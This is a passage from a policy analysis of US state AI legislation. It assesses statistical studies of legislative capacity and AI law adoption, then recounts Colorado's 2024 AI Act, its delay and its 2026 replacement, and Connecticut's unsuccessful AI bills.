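Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control, and stories by 34 percent. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff 2024) adds that engagement was much higher in legislatures with more capacity and in states that had not yet passed an AI law. The capacity finding suggests that staff matter partly because an office with an aide is more likely to open an unsolicited email about a technical subject and act on it. Free information may therefore widen the gap between legislatures, since the offices that need it most are the least likely to use it.

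That is only a correlation, because the researchers could assign emails at random but not staff, and professional legislatures differ from others in many ways. The experiment also measured clicks rather than the passage of laws. Still, it covered nearly every state legislator in the country, so it avoids the bias of studying only successful bills.

In December 2021 the researchers invited the same legislators to take a survey. Only about 2 percent answered, or 129 offices in 44 states, and none were in California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 percent of the respondents but 54 percent of all legislators. The respondents' legislatures had an average Squire score of 0.20, compared with 0.22 for all legislators, so the answers did not come mainly from well-staffed states.

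Among these respondents, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, and 45 percent supported requiring companies to assess the risks of some AI products. Neither figure differed significantly between the parties. The parties did differ over how to regulate, with 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support legislation to increase the government's own AI capacity and expertise.

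If that last gap holds more widely, some states may lack AI expertise because their legislators don't want to pay for it. It would then be hard to separate the effects of capacity and ideology by comparing well-staffed and poorly staffed states. But the gap comes from roughly 84 Republicans and 43 Democrats who chose to answer a survey about AI, and the emails of the previous weeks may have influenced some of them.

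### Testing which states adopted AI laws

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct statistical test of legislative capacity. It uses 181 AI bills from NCSL's database, covering 2018 to August 2022. States had enacted 27 of them, or 15 percent. The paper uses event history analysis, as Mintrom had for school choice. Its main model drops a state once it has its first AI law, and a second version keeps the state in the data so that it can adopt several laws.

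The models contain fifteen variables, including income, unemployment, the size of the state's economy, education, party control, neighbors' laws and legislative professionalism. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. They were somewhat more likely to do so when Democrats controlled the whole government or the state's economy was large, though both results were significant only at the 10 percent level. A neighbor's adoption made no clear difference, whereas states widely copied one another's privacy laws.

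The inflation result is weaker than it looks because the researchers used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so the estimate depends on a few yearly figures. Unemployment varies by state, but it rose sharply in 2020, when the pandemic also disrupted legislative sessions. Jacobson and colleagues' list has only two AI measures from that year, compared with eight from 2019. Legislators may have feared that voters would associate AI with lost jobs, as Parinandi and colleagues suggest, or they may have lacked time for AI bills.

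The estimates for professionalism differ in direction. The table also includes a model of whether legislators introduced AI bills and, from the article's supplementary materials, a model of how far a bill advanced, scored from 0 (no bill) to 4 (signed by the governor).

| What the model explains | Coefficient on professionalism | Standard error | Coefficient ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's first AI law | 3.45 | 4.53 | 0.76 |
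| Any AI law, including later ones | 0.47 | 3.27 | 0.14 |
| Introduction of an AI bill | 5.58 | 3.41 | 1.64 |
| How far an AI bill advanced | −2.117 | 1.181 | −1.79 |

The standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the number in the last column is above about 2 or below about −2. None of the four estimates meets that threshold, although the negative one is significant at the looser 10 percent level.

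A null result like this can mean that capacity doesn't matter or that the data can't tell. To see which, take the coefficient of 3.45 and compare two states whose Squire scores differ by 0.2, slightly less than the difference between Utah and Illinois. In this type of model, the odds of adoption change by a factor of e raised to the power of the coefficient times the difference:

e^(3.45 × 0.2) = e^0.69 ≈ 2

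The best estimate is therefore that the more professional legislature has twice the odds of adopting a first AI law in a given year. The 95 percent range for the coefficient is 3.45 ± 1.96 × 4.53, or about −5.4 to 12.3, which by the same formula means odds between about 0.3 and 12 times those of the less professional legislature.

If the state with the less professional legislature has a 10 percent chance of adopting a law that year, the best estimate for the more professional one is about 18 percent. But the data are consistent with anything from about 4 to 57 percent, so the result provides little evidence for or against the capacity theory.

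The range is wide mainly because there were so few laws. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten events per variable, but 27 enacted bills over fifteen variables give fewer than two. The effects of professionalism and economic size are also hard to separate in the model, because states with more professional legislatures tend to have larger economies.

One plausible explanation for the negative coefficient in the last row is that well-staffed legislatures introduce many AI bills and then stop most of them. But that model uses a single coefficient for every step from introduction to signing, so it can't describe both effects if professionalism increases introductions and reduces passage. A separate test of what happens to bills after introduction would be more informative.

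The number of earlier AI bills in the state is the closest these models come to measuring a champion. In the first-adoption model its coefficient is 0.69, so each earlier bill roughly doubled the odds of a first law, as one would expect if sponsors succeed by trying again. But the variable counts bills from all sponsors, so ten bills from ten legislators who each lost interest would count the same as ten from one persistent senator. In the model that includes later laws, the coefficient drops to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

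Parinandi and colleagues also examined 3,003 votes by individual legislators. Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support AI bills that protected consumers, with an estimated 84 percent chance of voting yes, compared with 99.8 percent for Democrats. Party made no clear difference on other AI bills, most of which promoted economic development. In most of the models, members of a committee that handled a consumer bill were slightly more likely to vote for it, perhaps because they understood it better. But bills that reach a final vote nearly always pass, so these votes can't show what happened to sponsors whose bills died in committee.

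In the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi named consumer advocacy groups as the entrepreneurs behind consumer protection laws and large technology companies as those behind development laws. Clayton's role in Idaho does not fit this division, because a trade group for bail insurers helped write a law that protects defendants. Parinandi also said the data were already dated because they end before ChatGPT's release. According to the podcast's introduction, "institutional capacity" shapes where these policies appear, but the published coefficients don't support that claim.

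The article describes Idaho as prohibiting algorithmic bias in sentencing and bail, although Idaho's legislators had removed the bias requirement to get the bill passed. A large data set can easily hide what a law does, because an adoption model counts this law as one "yes" with or without the requirement.

### Ranking states by the number of bills

*The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) compared legislative professionalism with the number of AI bills in 43 states during the 2023 and 2024 regular sessions, using software to find the bills by keyword. California, New York and Massachusetts, which have highly professional, Democratic-controlled legislatures, had many AI bills. North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho, which have less professional, Republican-controlled legislatures, had one each.

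Three states stood out from the pattern:

| State | Rank on professionalism, of 43 | Rank on number of AI bills |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 6 | 13 |
| Texas | 24 | 7 |
| Virginia | 33 | 5 |

Texas's high rank is more surprising than Virginia's because the Texas legislature held only one regular session in those two years, while most others held two. An active sponsor might explain why both states rank so high, but so might a large population or a big technology industry. Langehennig's chart does not separate professionalism from party control either, since six of the ten most professional legislatures were Democratic and eight of the ten least professional were Republican.

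Langehennig uses the number of bills as a rough sign of innovation and calls it a somewhat blunt measure. Idaho passed the first law on pretrial risk scores in 2019 but produced only one AI bill in 2023 and 2024, so a count from those years would rank it among the laggards despite its early lead in regulation. The drop is also what one would expect if the 2019 law had depended on Chaney and Clayton rather than on lasting interest in AI among Idaho's legislators.

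### The Brookings comparisons

Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a series of studies of the AI bills of 2025. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) groups 385 bills by theme and examines which kinds of states introduced many of them. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which sorts states by whether they meet certain conditions, such as high income or a Democratic governor, and looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. Unlike a regression, this method doesn't estimate how much each condition contributes.

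States with many bills tended to have younger residents and to be richer and more Democratic. The researchers concluded that a lack of capacity and a lack of political will hold other states back. However, they inferred capacity largely from income, and a rich state can have a poorly equipped legislature. Their examples of high-income states include New Hampshire and Wyoming, whose legislatures are among the five that score lowest on the Squire index.

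*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined the outcomes of 386 bills as of October 20, 2025. Bills on responsible governance, which the researchers describe as standard institution-building, passed most often, at 44 of 114, or 38.6 percent. Only 15.5 percent of the bills on transparency and trust passed, and bills to protect individuals passed even less often. A state that concentrates on its own use of AI will therefore look more effective than one that tries to regulate companies.

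Richer and better-educated states had more failed bills and higher failure rates. Denford and colleagues suggest that these states write more ambitious and technical bills, which attract more opposition and closer scrutiny. That is plausible, but they did not measure ambition or scrutiny. They also found that states with few technical workers tended not to pass bills, so education appears to help at one point in the process and hinder at another.

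Legislative calendars may explain part of the result. In October, the same bill stuck in committee would count as "active" in a state that carries unfinished bills over to the next year and as "failed" in one that doesn't. The study's six conditions are income, poverty, workforce skills, business environment, the governor's party and the state's usual vote, and do not include carryover rules.

The series also omits legislative staff, session length and turnover, so it can't test whether legislative capacity helps a state pass AI laws, even though the word "capacity" appears in it often. Fifty states are few for this method, because six conditions that can each be high or low make 64 possible combinations.

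The studies also differ in which bills they include. Brookings had less than a third as many AI bills for 2025 as MultiState. In August, Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* listed 53 bills on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material and reported that none had become law. MultiState counted 67 deepfake laws for the whole year. MultiState's category is broader, and governors may have signed some of these laws after August, but most legislatures finish their regular sessions by the summer. The Brookings list probably missed many of the laws that passed most easily, which would distort any comparison of success rates.

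### What a better test would need

None of these studies identifies champions across all states or measures how good the laws were. Researchers could do both with existing records, though it would take a lot of reading.

Researchers would have to decide who counts as a champion before looking at the results. For example, they could count a legislator as a champion in 2024 if that person had sponsored AI bills in at least two earlier sessions, then see what the state passed in 2025 and 2026. Sponsors and dates are in public databases such as LegiScan, which Parinandi and colleagues used to find votes. This rule would include persistent sponsors whose bills failed, and a survey like Mintrom's could add members who worked mainly as negotiators.

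Researchers could score each law's quality by having two people who don't know the state or the sponsor grade the text on its definitions, duties and enforcement. The two could work separately and then settle their differences, as Parinandi's coders did when they sorted bills into consumer protection and other kinds. It takes time to learn whether a law needed an emergency rewrite, received enforcement money or survived in court, so the researchers would have to check every law at the same age, perhaps two years after signing. They would also need to grade ambition separately, because otherwise a state that only required chatbots to identify themselves would look more competent than one that attempted something like Colorado's broad 2024 act on high-risk AI.

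Studies need better measures of legislative capacity. Models should include staff, session days and turnover as separate variables, and a count of the staff who know technology law would also help. Researchers can compare a state before and after a sponsor arrives or leaves, but they can seldom do the same for capacity because it changes slowly. North Dakota's plan to hire 50 more legislative staff is a rare chance to make that comparison.

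More laws would make the estimates more precise. Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) counted nearly 900 state AI bills from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 142 became law, about five times as many laws as in Parinandi and colleagues' data. If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of laws, the standard error of 3.27 in the model that includes later laws would fall to about 1.4. For two states that differ by 0.2 on the Squire index, the odds could then be off by a factor of about 1.75 in either direction, compared with about 3.6 now. These figures are rough because VCU may have counted differently and several laws from one state are not independent evidence.

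A study of the quality of AI laws would have far fewer to work with, since only 28 of MultiState's 2025 laws put specific duties on private developers or users. Testing whether champions matter more where staff are scarce would mean splitting those 28 into four groups, by whether the state had a champion and whether it had much staff. Some groups might contain only two or three laws, so much of the evidence would still have to come from detailed histories of individual states.

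## The multistate working group and Colorado's AI Act, 2023 to 2026

James Maroney, the Connecticut senator who had carried his state's privacy law, wanted legislators to agree on common terms for AI before their states passed conflicting laws. He described his plan for a national group in May 2023. That September, more than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* (2024). By October 2024, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had over 200 members from at least 45 states. Maroney said the group grew out of work on the privacy laws, when technology companies had told legislators "loud and clear" that they disliked a patchwork of state rules.

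### What the Future of Privacy Forum supplied

The Future of Privacy Forum organized the group's meetings, handled its administration and found speakers, according to its *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*. Its staff had earlier answered colleagues' questions for the sponsor of Virginia's privacy law. Ten legislators, three of them Republicans, and an official from California's privacy agency formed a steering committee that chose the topics. Sessions with outside experts alternated with closed sessions for lawmakers and their aides. Maroney said in Government Technology's *Conn. Lawmaker Leads Large-Scale Talks on AI Regulations* (2024) that the group was meeting twice a month by late 2024.

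A member with no policy aide could therefore get regular briefings for free. But the forum did not write or endorse bills, so members who wanted a shared text had to produce it themselves. In December 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states signed IAPP's *Open letter* (2024), promising draft bills by early January and online sessions to collect comments. The signers agreed that people should know when AI makes an important decision about them and that humans should be able to oversee such systems. They included Daniel Zolnikov, Whitney Westerfield, Sara Love and Monique Priestley, who had all resisted industry text in their states' privacy debates.

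The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) had called itself a "neutral convenor" when it publicized the group that October. In February 2025 its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, announced that the forum was withdrawing. He feared that misperceptions about the group would damage the forum's wider work. Opponents of state AI laws had attacked the forum on social media and elsewhere as too friendly to regulation. Reporters had earlier asked, after Virginia's privacy law, whether it was too close to Amazon. Polonetsky denied that the forum worked "to import European-style regulation into US states" and said that over 90 percent of its funding came from the private sector.

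Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy has since started a similar service. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) announced that the center first convened legislators and their staff on September 26, 2025. Sessions are by invitation, legislators again steer the choice of topics, and a council of academics gives advice. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* described this as a new group that would give legislators a fresh start, so it succeeds Maroney's group in function but is a separate body. The new group's stated focus is "knowledge building rather than outcomes", which puts it further from drafting bills than Maroney's was.

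### The draft that two senators shared

The working group's most important product came from two of its members, Maroney and Robert Rodriguez. Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the Colorado Senate's majority leader, had cosponsored his state's privacy law in 2021. After the group's first seven meetings, the two coordinated their drafting and circulated a text to interested parties before the 2024 sessions opened, according to Byte Back (2024). Maroney filed his bill in early February. Rodriguez filed SB 24-205 on April 10, and it largely followed the latest version of Connecticut's bill, with some local changes such as giving the attorney general the power to write rules.

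Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit that had wanted a stricter bill, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the Colorado bill essentially went back to a model bill from a company that sells human-resources software. That company, Workday, said it had talked to lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Both statements can be true, since Colorado copied from Connecticut's bill.

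As passed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions were those about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The act divided duties between developers, who make or substantially modify a system, and deployers, who use it. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of unlawful discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it.

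Suppose a software firm sold a retail chain a program that ranks job applicants. The firm had to give the chain a summary of the training data and explain the program's known limits and how it had been tested for discrimination. The firm also had to publish a summary of its high-risk products and how it managed their risks. If it learned that the program had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers.

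The chain had to run a risk management program and assess the software's impact every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. It had to tell applicants beforehand that it was using the software. It had to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible. Businesses with fewer than fifty employees could skip the risk program and the assessments under certain conditions.

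A company that followed the requirements gained a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which the attorney general would have to rebut. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

### Twenty-eight days in the legislature

Rodriguez introduced the bill four weeks before the session ended on May 8. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records the dates and votes. On April 24 the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's entire text and approved it 3 to 2. The Senate postponed its debate three times before passing the bill 23 to 11 on May 3. A House committee approved it 7 to 4 the next day. The House passed it 41 to 22 on the last day of the session, and the Senate accepted the House's changes a few hours later. Legislators adopted nine amendments.

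Some of the changes won support. As introduced, the bill also covered developers of general-purpose models and required labels on AI-generated content, and it would have taken effect in July 2025. The *Fiscal Note* (2024) from the nonpartisan Colorado Legislative Council Staff, published two days after the bill was introduced, describes that version. Legislators dropped both sets of duties, removed criminal justice from the list of consequential decisions, and delayed the effective date to February 2026. A companion bill enlarged a task force to study the subject further.

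In Connecticut, Maroney's version passed the Senate on April 24 and then died because Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, had taken no public position when his legislature voted. Both bills had persistent Senate sponsors and nearly the same text, so the governors seem to explain the different results better than the sponsors do.

### A signature with reservations

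Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* (2024) quotes his letter to legislators, in which he said he was signing "with reservations" and that the act created "a complex compliance regime". He felt able to sign because the act would not take effect immediately, and he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it did.

Business groups had asked for a veto. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill "rushed" and complained that nobody had analyzed which harms existing laws left uncovered. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, said there had been "very little opportunity for the industry to pressure test and provide input". It also objected that the definition of AI could cover all software and that rejected applicants could appeal any decision they disliked. Workday, however, congratulated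 the governor. Scherer complained instead about weak enforcement and wide exemptions, but thought the bill was as good as he could hope for.

Less than four weeks after the signing, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) published an open letter promising changes. Phil Weiser was the attorney general, who would have to enforce the act. The three promised to:

- narrow the definition of AI systems to the riskiest ones;
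- put the duties on developers and spare small companies that use other firms' software;
- replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact;
- turn the consumer's appeal into a complaint to the attorney general.

They also said they were open to delaying the law. Rodriguez, its champion, had thus agreed to remove much of it, twenty months before any company had to comply.

### The failed repair and the delay

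Industry groups soon used the letter to propose specific amendments. Champoux (2024) cited it in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, a presentation to the task force on behalf of the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce. The groups wanted time to correct violations, no duty to report discrimination to the state, and narrower definitions of discrimination, high-risk systems and substantial factors.

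Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original act, introduced SB 25-318 in the 2025 session to amend the act. Analysts were still revising its *Fiscal Note* (2025) on May 1. Businesses and consumer advocates could not agree, and the bill failed.

Polis called a special session for August 2025, partly to deal with the act, though The Colorado Sun had considered one highly unlikely in June 2024. TechEquity Action's *A Call to Strengthen Colorado's AI Leadership in the Special Session* (2025) told Polis that the group's community work showed "a clear call for stronger AI protections". Some legislators sponsored bills to repeal the act. A Senate committee killed one on the session's first day, August 21. The same day, the legislature's analysts published a *Fiscal Note* (2025) on another and marked the note as preliminary because they lacked time. The rival bills died,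 and legislators agreed only to postpone the act to June 30, 2026.

### A replacement written outside the legislature

In October 2025 Polis appointed a working group of people from technology companies, other businesses, labor and the law. They met for months and published a complete bill in March 2026. The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) is labeled "Version: KILO", and since K is the eleventh letter, it was probably the eleventh draft.

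Rodriguez introduced the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on May 1. His cosponsors were the Senate president, the House majority leader and the assistant majority leader. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 on May 7, the House passed it 57 to 6 on May 9, and the Senate accepted the House's amendment on May 12. Polis signed it two days later. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) that legislators had adopted the group's proposal "nearly verbatim", while Colorado House Democrats (2026) wrote only that the bill contained many of the group's recommendations.

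The new law covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or ranking, that people use in decisions about an individual. The law applies when that output "materially influences" a consequential decision.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Removed; existing discrimination law applies |
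| Risk program and yearly impact assessments | Yes | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Extensive | Shorter |
| Notice to consumers before a decision | Yes | Yes, in a more flexible form |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, after an adverse decision |
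| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can change the decision |
| Time to correct violations | None guaranteed | 60 days where possible, until 2030 |
| Attorney general's rules | Optional | Partly compulsory |
| Lawsuits by consumers under the act | No | No |

The new act also drops legal services from the list of decisions it covers. In discrimination lawsuits under existing law, it requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer. A developer is generally not liable if the deployer used the product in a way the developer had not intended or documented. A contract cannot shift liability for one party's own discrimination to the other, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

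The industry groups got most of what they had asked for in December 2024, but not everything they had been promised in the June 2024 letter. Companies that use other firms' software must still provide notices and explanations, and rejected applicants can still ask for a human to reconsider the decision instead of only complaining to the attorney general. The standard for that review is stricter in one respect, because the reviewer may not simply defer to the software.

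### The xAI lawsuit and the rules still to come

In April 2026, after the working group published its proposal, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act. It argued that parts of the act violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The equal-protection claim was likely aimed at an exception that let companies use AI to widen their applicant pools to increase diversity. The US Justice Department moved to join the case.

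The court paused enforcement on April 27 at the joint request of Weiser's office and xAI. The order covers any replacement the legislature passed in the same session. It bars Weiser from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement while a case continues. xAI had until June 11 to file that request. The replacement removed most of the provisions xAI had attacked, so many of xAI's claims may no longer matter. But if the order still stands in January, companies that ignore the new law will face no penalty at first.

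The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. By then the office must finish rules on what companies tell people after an adverse decision and on the rights those people then have. It published draft rules on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. The office chose to write rules for a separate 2026 chatbot law at the same time.

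The most important open question is what "materially influence" means. The act covers an output that affects the decision and is more than a "de minimis" factor (one too small to matter). In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asks the public to choose between two definitions. Under one, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is trifling or incidental, even when other factors counted for more. Under the other, it can be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

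A landlord might see that a program has scored an applicant as high-risk, read two bad references, and reject the applicant mainly because of the references. Under the stricter definition, the landlord would probably owe the applicant an explanation and a human review, because the score supported the rejection and the landlord had read it before deciding. Under the looser definition, the landlord could avoid both duties by showing that the references were substantial evidence and that the decision rested on them rather than on the score. Most employers and lenders look at more than one piece of evidence, so the choice of definition could determine whether the law covers most automated scoring or only a small part of it.

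### How the two laws do on the five checks

The 2024 act listed technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, that were not high-risk unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. The list excluded nothing, because a system that did neither was already not high-risk. State bodies also disagreed about what the act covered. The courts' administration assumed that it covered any work done by a computer instead of a person, and estimated that complying would cost $673,957 in the first year. The *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) records that the legislature's analysts rejected that estimate because they read the definition more narrowly.

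The replacement act has clearer exclusions, but it leaves the attorney general to define its central term. The Department of Law also points out that the act does not explicitly address the common arrangement in which a company relies on a system run by somebody else, such as an employer that hires through a staffing agency. Six months of negotiation among specialists had not settled which of the two owes the applicant a notice, and the department is asking whether to specify this in its rules.

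Nobody had to comply with the 2024 act, so there is no direct evidence that its duties were unworkable. It let companies rely on recognized frameworks, including the federal AI risk management framework, much as Ohio's data protection law had done for cybersecurity. A large bank might have complied easily, but a sixty-person company using several AI products would have had more trouble. The newer duties are easier to carry out because they consist mainly of notices, explanations and reviews on request.

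Colorado's 2024 AI Act and its replacement both make the attorney general the enforcer, but neither provides much money. The legislature gave no agency any funds in 2024, because its analysts assumed that the act did not apply to existing state computer systems. By 2026 many ordinary office programs had AI features, and the state's technology office was cataloging them, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Fiscal Note* (2026). For the replacement, the analysts first proposed $100,403 to pay most of one lawyer's salary for a year while the attorney general's department wrote the rules. Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2026) cut this to $46,190 two days later and budgeted nothing for enforcement in the following year.

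Colorado's 2024 act fails the test of avoiding an emergency rewrite, since the legislature needed a special session to postpone it and then repealed it. It is too early to judge the replacement, but its compulsory rules may arrive on the day it takes effect, which would leave companies little time to prepare.

The 2024 act never took effect, and no court ruled on whether it was constitutional. Its replacement is probably easier to defend in court because it no longer mentions algorithmic discrimination. It is too early to know whether the new law helps people who are wrongly refused a job or a loan.

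### Did Rodriguez outrun his legislature, or did a sound law give way to pressure?

Rodriguez has come close to the first view. "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," he said at the 2026 signing, and he called the earlier act "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). In 2024 the House had five days to examine a long, technical bill that had just changed. A careful reader with more time would probably have caught the useless list of exclusions.

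The legislature's staff also struggled to keep up. Their final analysis of the 2024 act, dated nearly three months after the signing, still described duties on general-purpose models that legislators had removed. It also listed district attorneys as enforcers, although the act gave that power to the attorney general alone. The staff had read the definition of AI so narrowly that they expected no costs for the state. A better-informed estimate might have slowed the bill by sending it to an appropriations committee, or led legislators to fund enforcement.

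Speed is a weaker explanation than business groups suggested. SB 26-189 spent 11 days in the legislature, compared with 28 for the original, and the analysts again marked their work as preliminary "due to time constraints". Yet the Colorado Technology Association did not call this bill rushed and praised "intentional stakeholder engagement". The difference was that the companies had negotiated the text before any legislator introduced it. Their complaint about 2024 was partly that they had had little influence, even though Rodriguez and Maroney had sent out a draft before the session.

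Consumer advocates describe the replacement as a loss. EPIC wrote that it "removes many important safety and testing requirements". Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat who voted for it, told the House that it "does nowhere near enough to protect the people of Colorado", according to KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). The record supports part of this view. Legislators could have repaired the 2024 act by correcting the list of exclusions, clarifying the definitions and funding the enforcer. Instead, they removed the duty of care, the impact assessments and the reports. These were policy choices that business groups had opposed since 2024, not drafting errors, so more legislative staff would not have ended the dispute over them.

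Federal pressure played a smaller part in the act's replacement. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws named Colorado's act, but the working group had already been meeting for about two months. xAI sued after the group had finished. The order and the lawsuit may have made legislators more willing to vote for the replacement, but Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised most of its changes in June 2024. Polis also supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, which Weiser opposed. The 2024 act therefore depended on a governor who did not want states to regulate AI in this way and who had signed it on the understanding that legislators would change it.

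Neither side got everything it wanted. The replacement keeps the notices and strengthens the human review, and a coalition of labor and consumer groups called it "a good first step". "Everybody lost and everybody won," Rodriguez said. Probably the 2024 act had real faults that could have been fixed, but its opponents, with the governor's help, got it replaced instead.

Rodriguez's personal effect was greatest in 2024. Without him, Colorado would probably have waited for another state to act first, since Maroney's bill had already failed and no other Colorado legislator had a comparable draft ready. As majority leader, he could get the bill through the Senate, but he could not make the governor defend it afterwards. By 2026 the governor's working group had written the text and almost every legislator supported it, so another legislative leader could have sponsored it just as well.

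## Connecticut, Virginia and Texas, 2023 to 2026

Connecticut took two years longer than Colorado to pass a broad AI law for companies, although Colorado had largely modeled its 2024 act on James Maroney's Connecticut bill. In the same period, Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat in Virginia's House of Delegates, and Giovanni Capriglione, the Texas Republican who had carried his state's privacy law, were also promoting broad AI bills. All three legislators had limited time to pass bills. Connecticut's 2024 session lasted three months (FOX61, 2024), Virginia's odd-year sessions last about six weeks, and Texas holds a regular session only every second year.

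Virginia's governor vetoed Maldonado's bill in 2025, and Texas enacted a narrow version of Capriglione's the same year. Maroney succeeded in 2026 on his third attempt.

### Two bills that the Connecticut House never voted on

Maroney began with a 2023 bill that required Connecticut's government to disclose how it used AI, and the House passed it unanimously, according to CT Mirror (2025). Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat and former businessman, signed it.

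In 2024 Maroney turned to regulating private companies. Senate leaders numbered his bill SB 2 to mark it as a priority of the Democratic majority. From July 2025, the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Senator Tony Hwang, a Republican, recalled that the state's privacy law had taken several years of talks with objectors, and said he would not vote for a bill if he was unsure what it would do. Senator Saud Anwar, a Democrat and a physician, replied that insurers were already using algorithms to deny medical claims within a second of receiving them. The Senate passed the bill 24 to 12 along party lines. That was exactly the two-thirds the Senate would have needed to override a veto, but an override also needs two-thirds of the House.

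The House speaker, Matt Ritter, had warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call a vote until Maroney dealt with the governor's objections to the first seven sections. Maroney narrowed the bill, but not enough. "We're stuck between him and the governor," Ritter said, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024). Lamont disliked threatening vetoes openly, and Ritter could spare him from doing so by leaving the bill off the House calendar. After the Senate vote, Ritter insisted that the administration say plainly whether it would veto the bill. Lamont said he would, and the bill died.

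Lamont's reasons were that the field was moving fast and that a state acting alone might drive companies away. He told a newspaper that Connecticut should work with a consortium of other states, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* by CBIA, the state's main business association. Maroney had already organized such a group, and SB 2 came out of it, so Lamont's main worry was probably that Connecticut would be among the first to act. Among the largest technology companies, Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, and Maroney said Google had moved from opposed to neutral. The Consumer Technology Association opposed it on behalf of more than 1,000 companies, most of them small or mid-sized.

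Maroney promised a "better bill" and a "bigger coalition" for the next year, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*. His 2025 version, also numbered SB 2, put duties on developers, deployers, and "integrators", which build another company's system into their own products. Lamont had his own bill that year, SB 1249. It offered an investment fund and a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test AI products under lighter rules. It also confirmed that existing discrimination law applies to AI.

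Maroney weakened the bill twice on the day of the Senate vote in May. In the morning he announced that he had replaced the mandates against discrimination with an incentive, which would protect companies from punitive damages if they followed a recognized governance framework. By the late-night vote he had removed both discrimination sections. He told Pluribus News that he had not done the work needed to build a bigger coalition (*Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*). The Senate passed the rest of the bill 32 to 4, according to News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*.

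Maroney's concessions had won over eight more senators but had not secured the governor's support. Lamont called the changes constructive, but his chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, thought it "too early" for a state with 1 percent of the country's population to be among the first to regulate. The House did not vote before the session ended on June 4. CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025) attributes the bill's failure to strong opposition from business and the administration.

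Some of Maroney's proposals passed in other bills. The legislature made it a crime to spread AI-generated intimate images without consent and put $500,000 into an online AI academy. That year's amendments to the privacy law also covered some automated decisions.

### What Maroney changed in 2026

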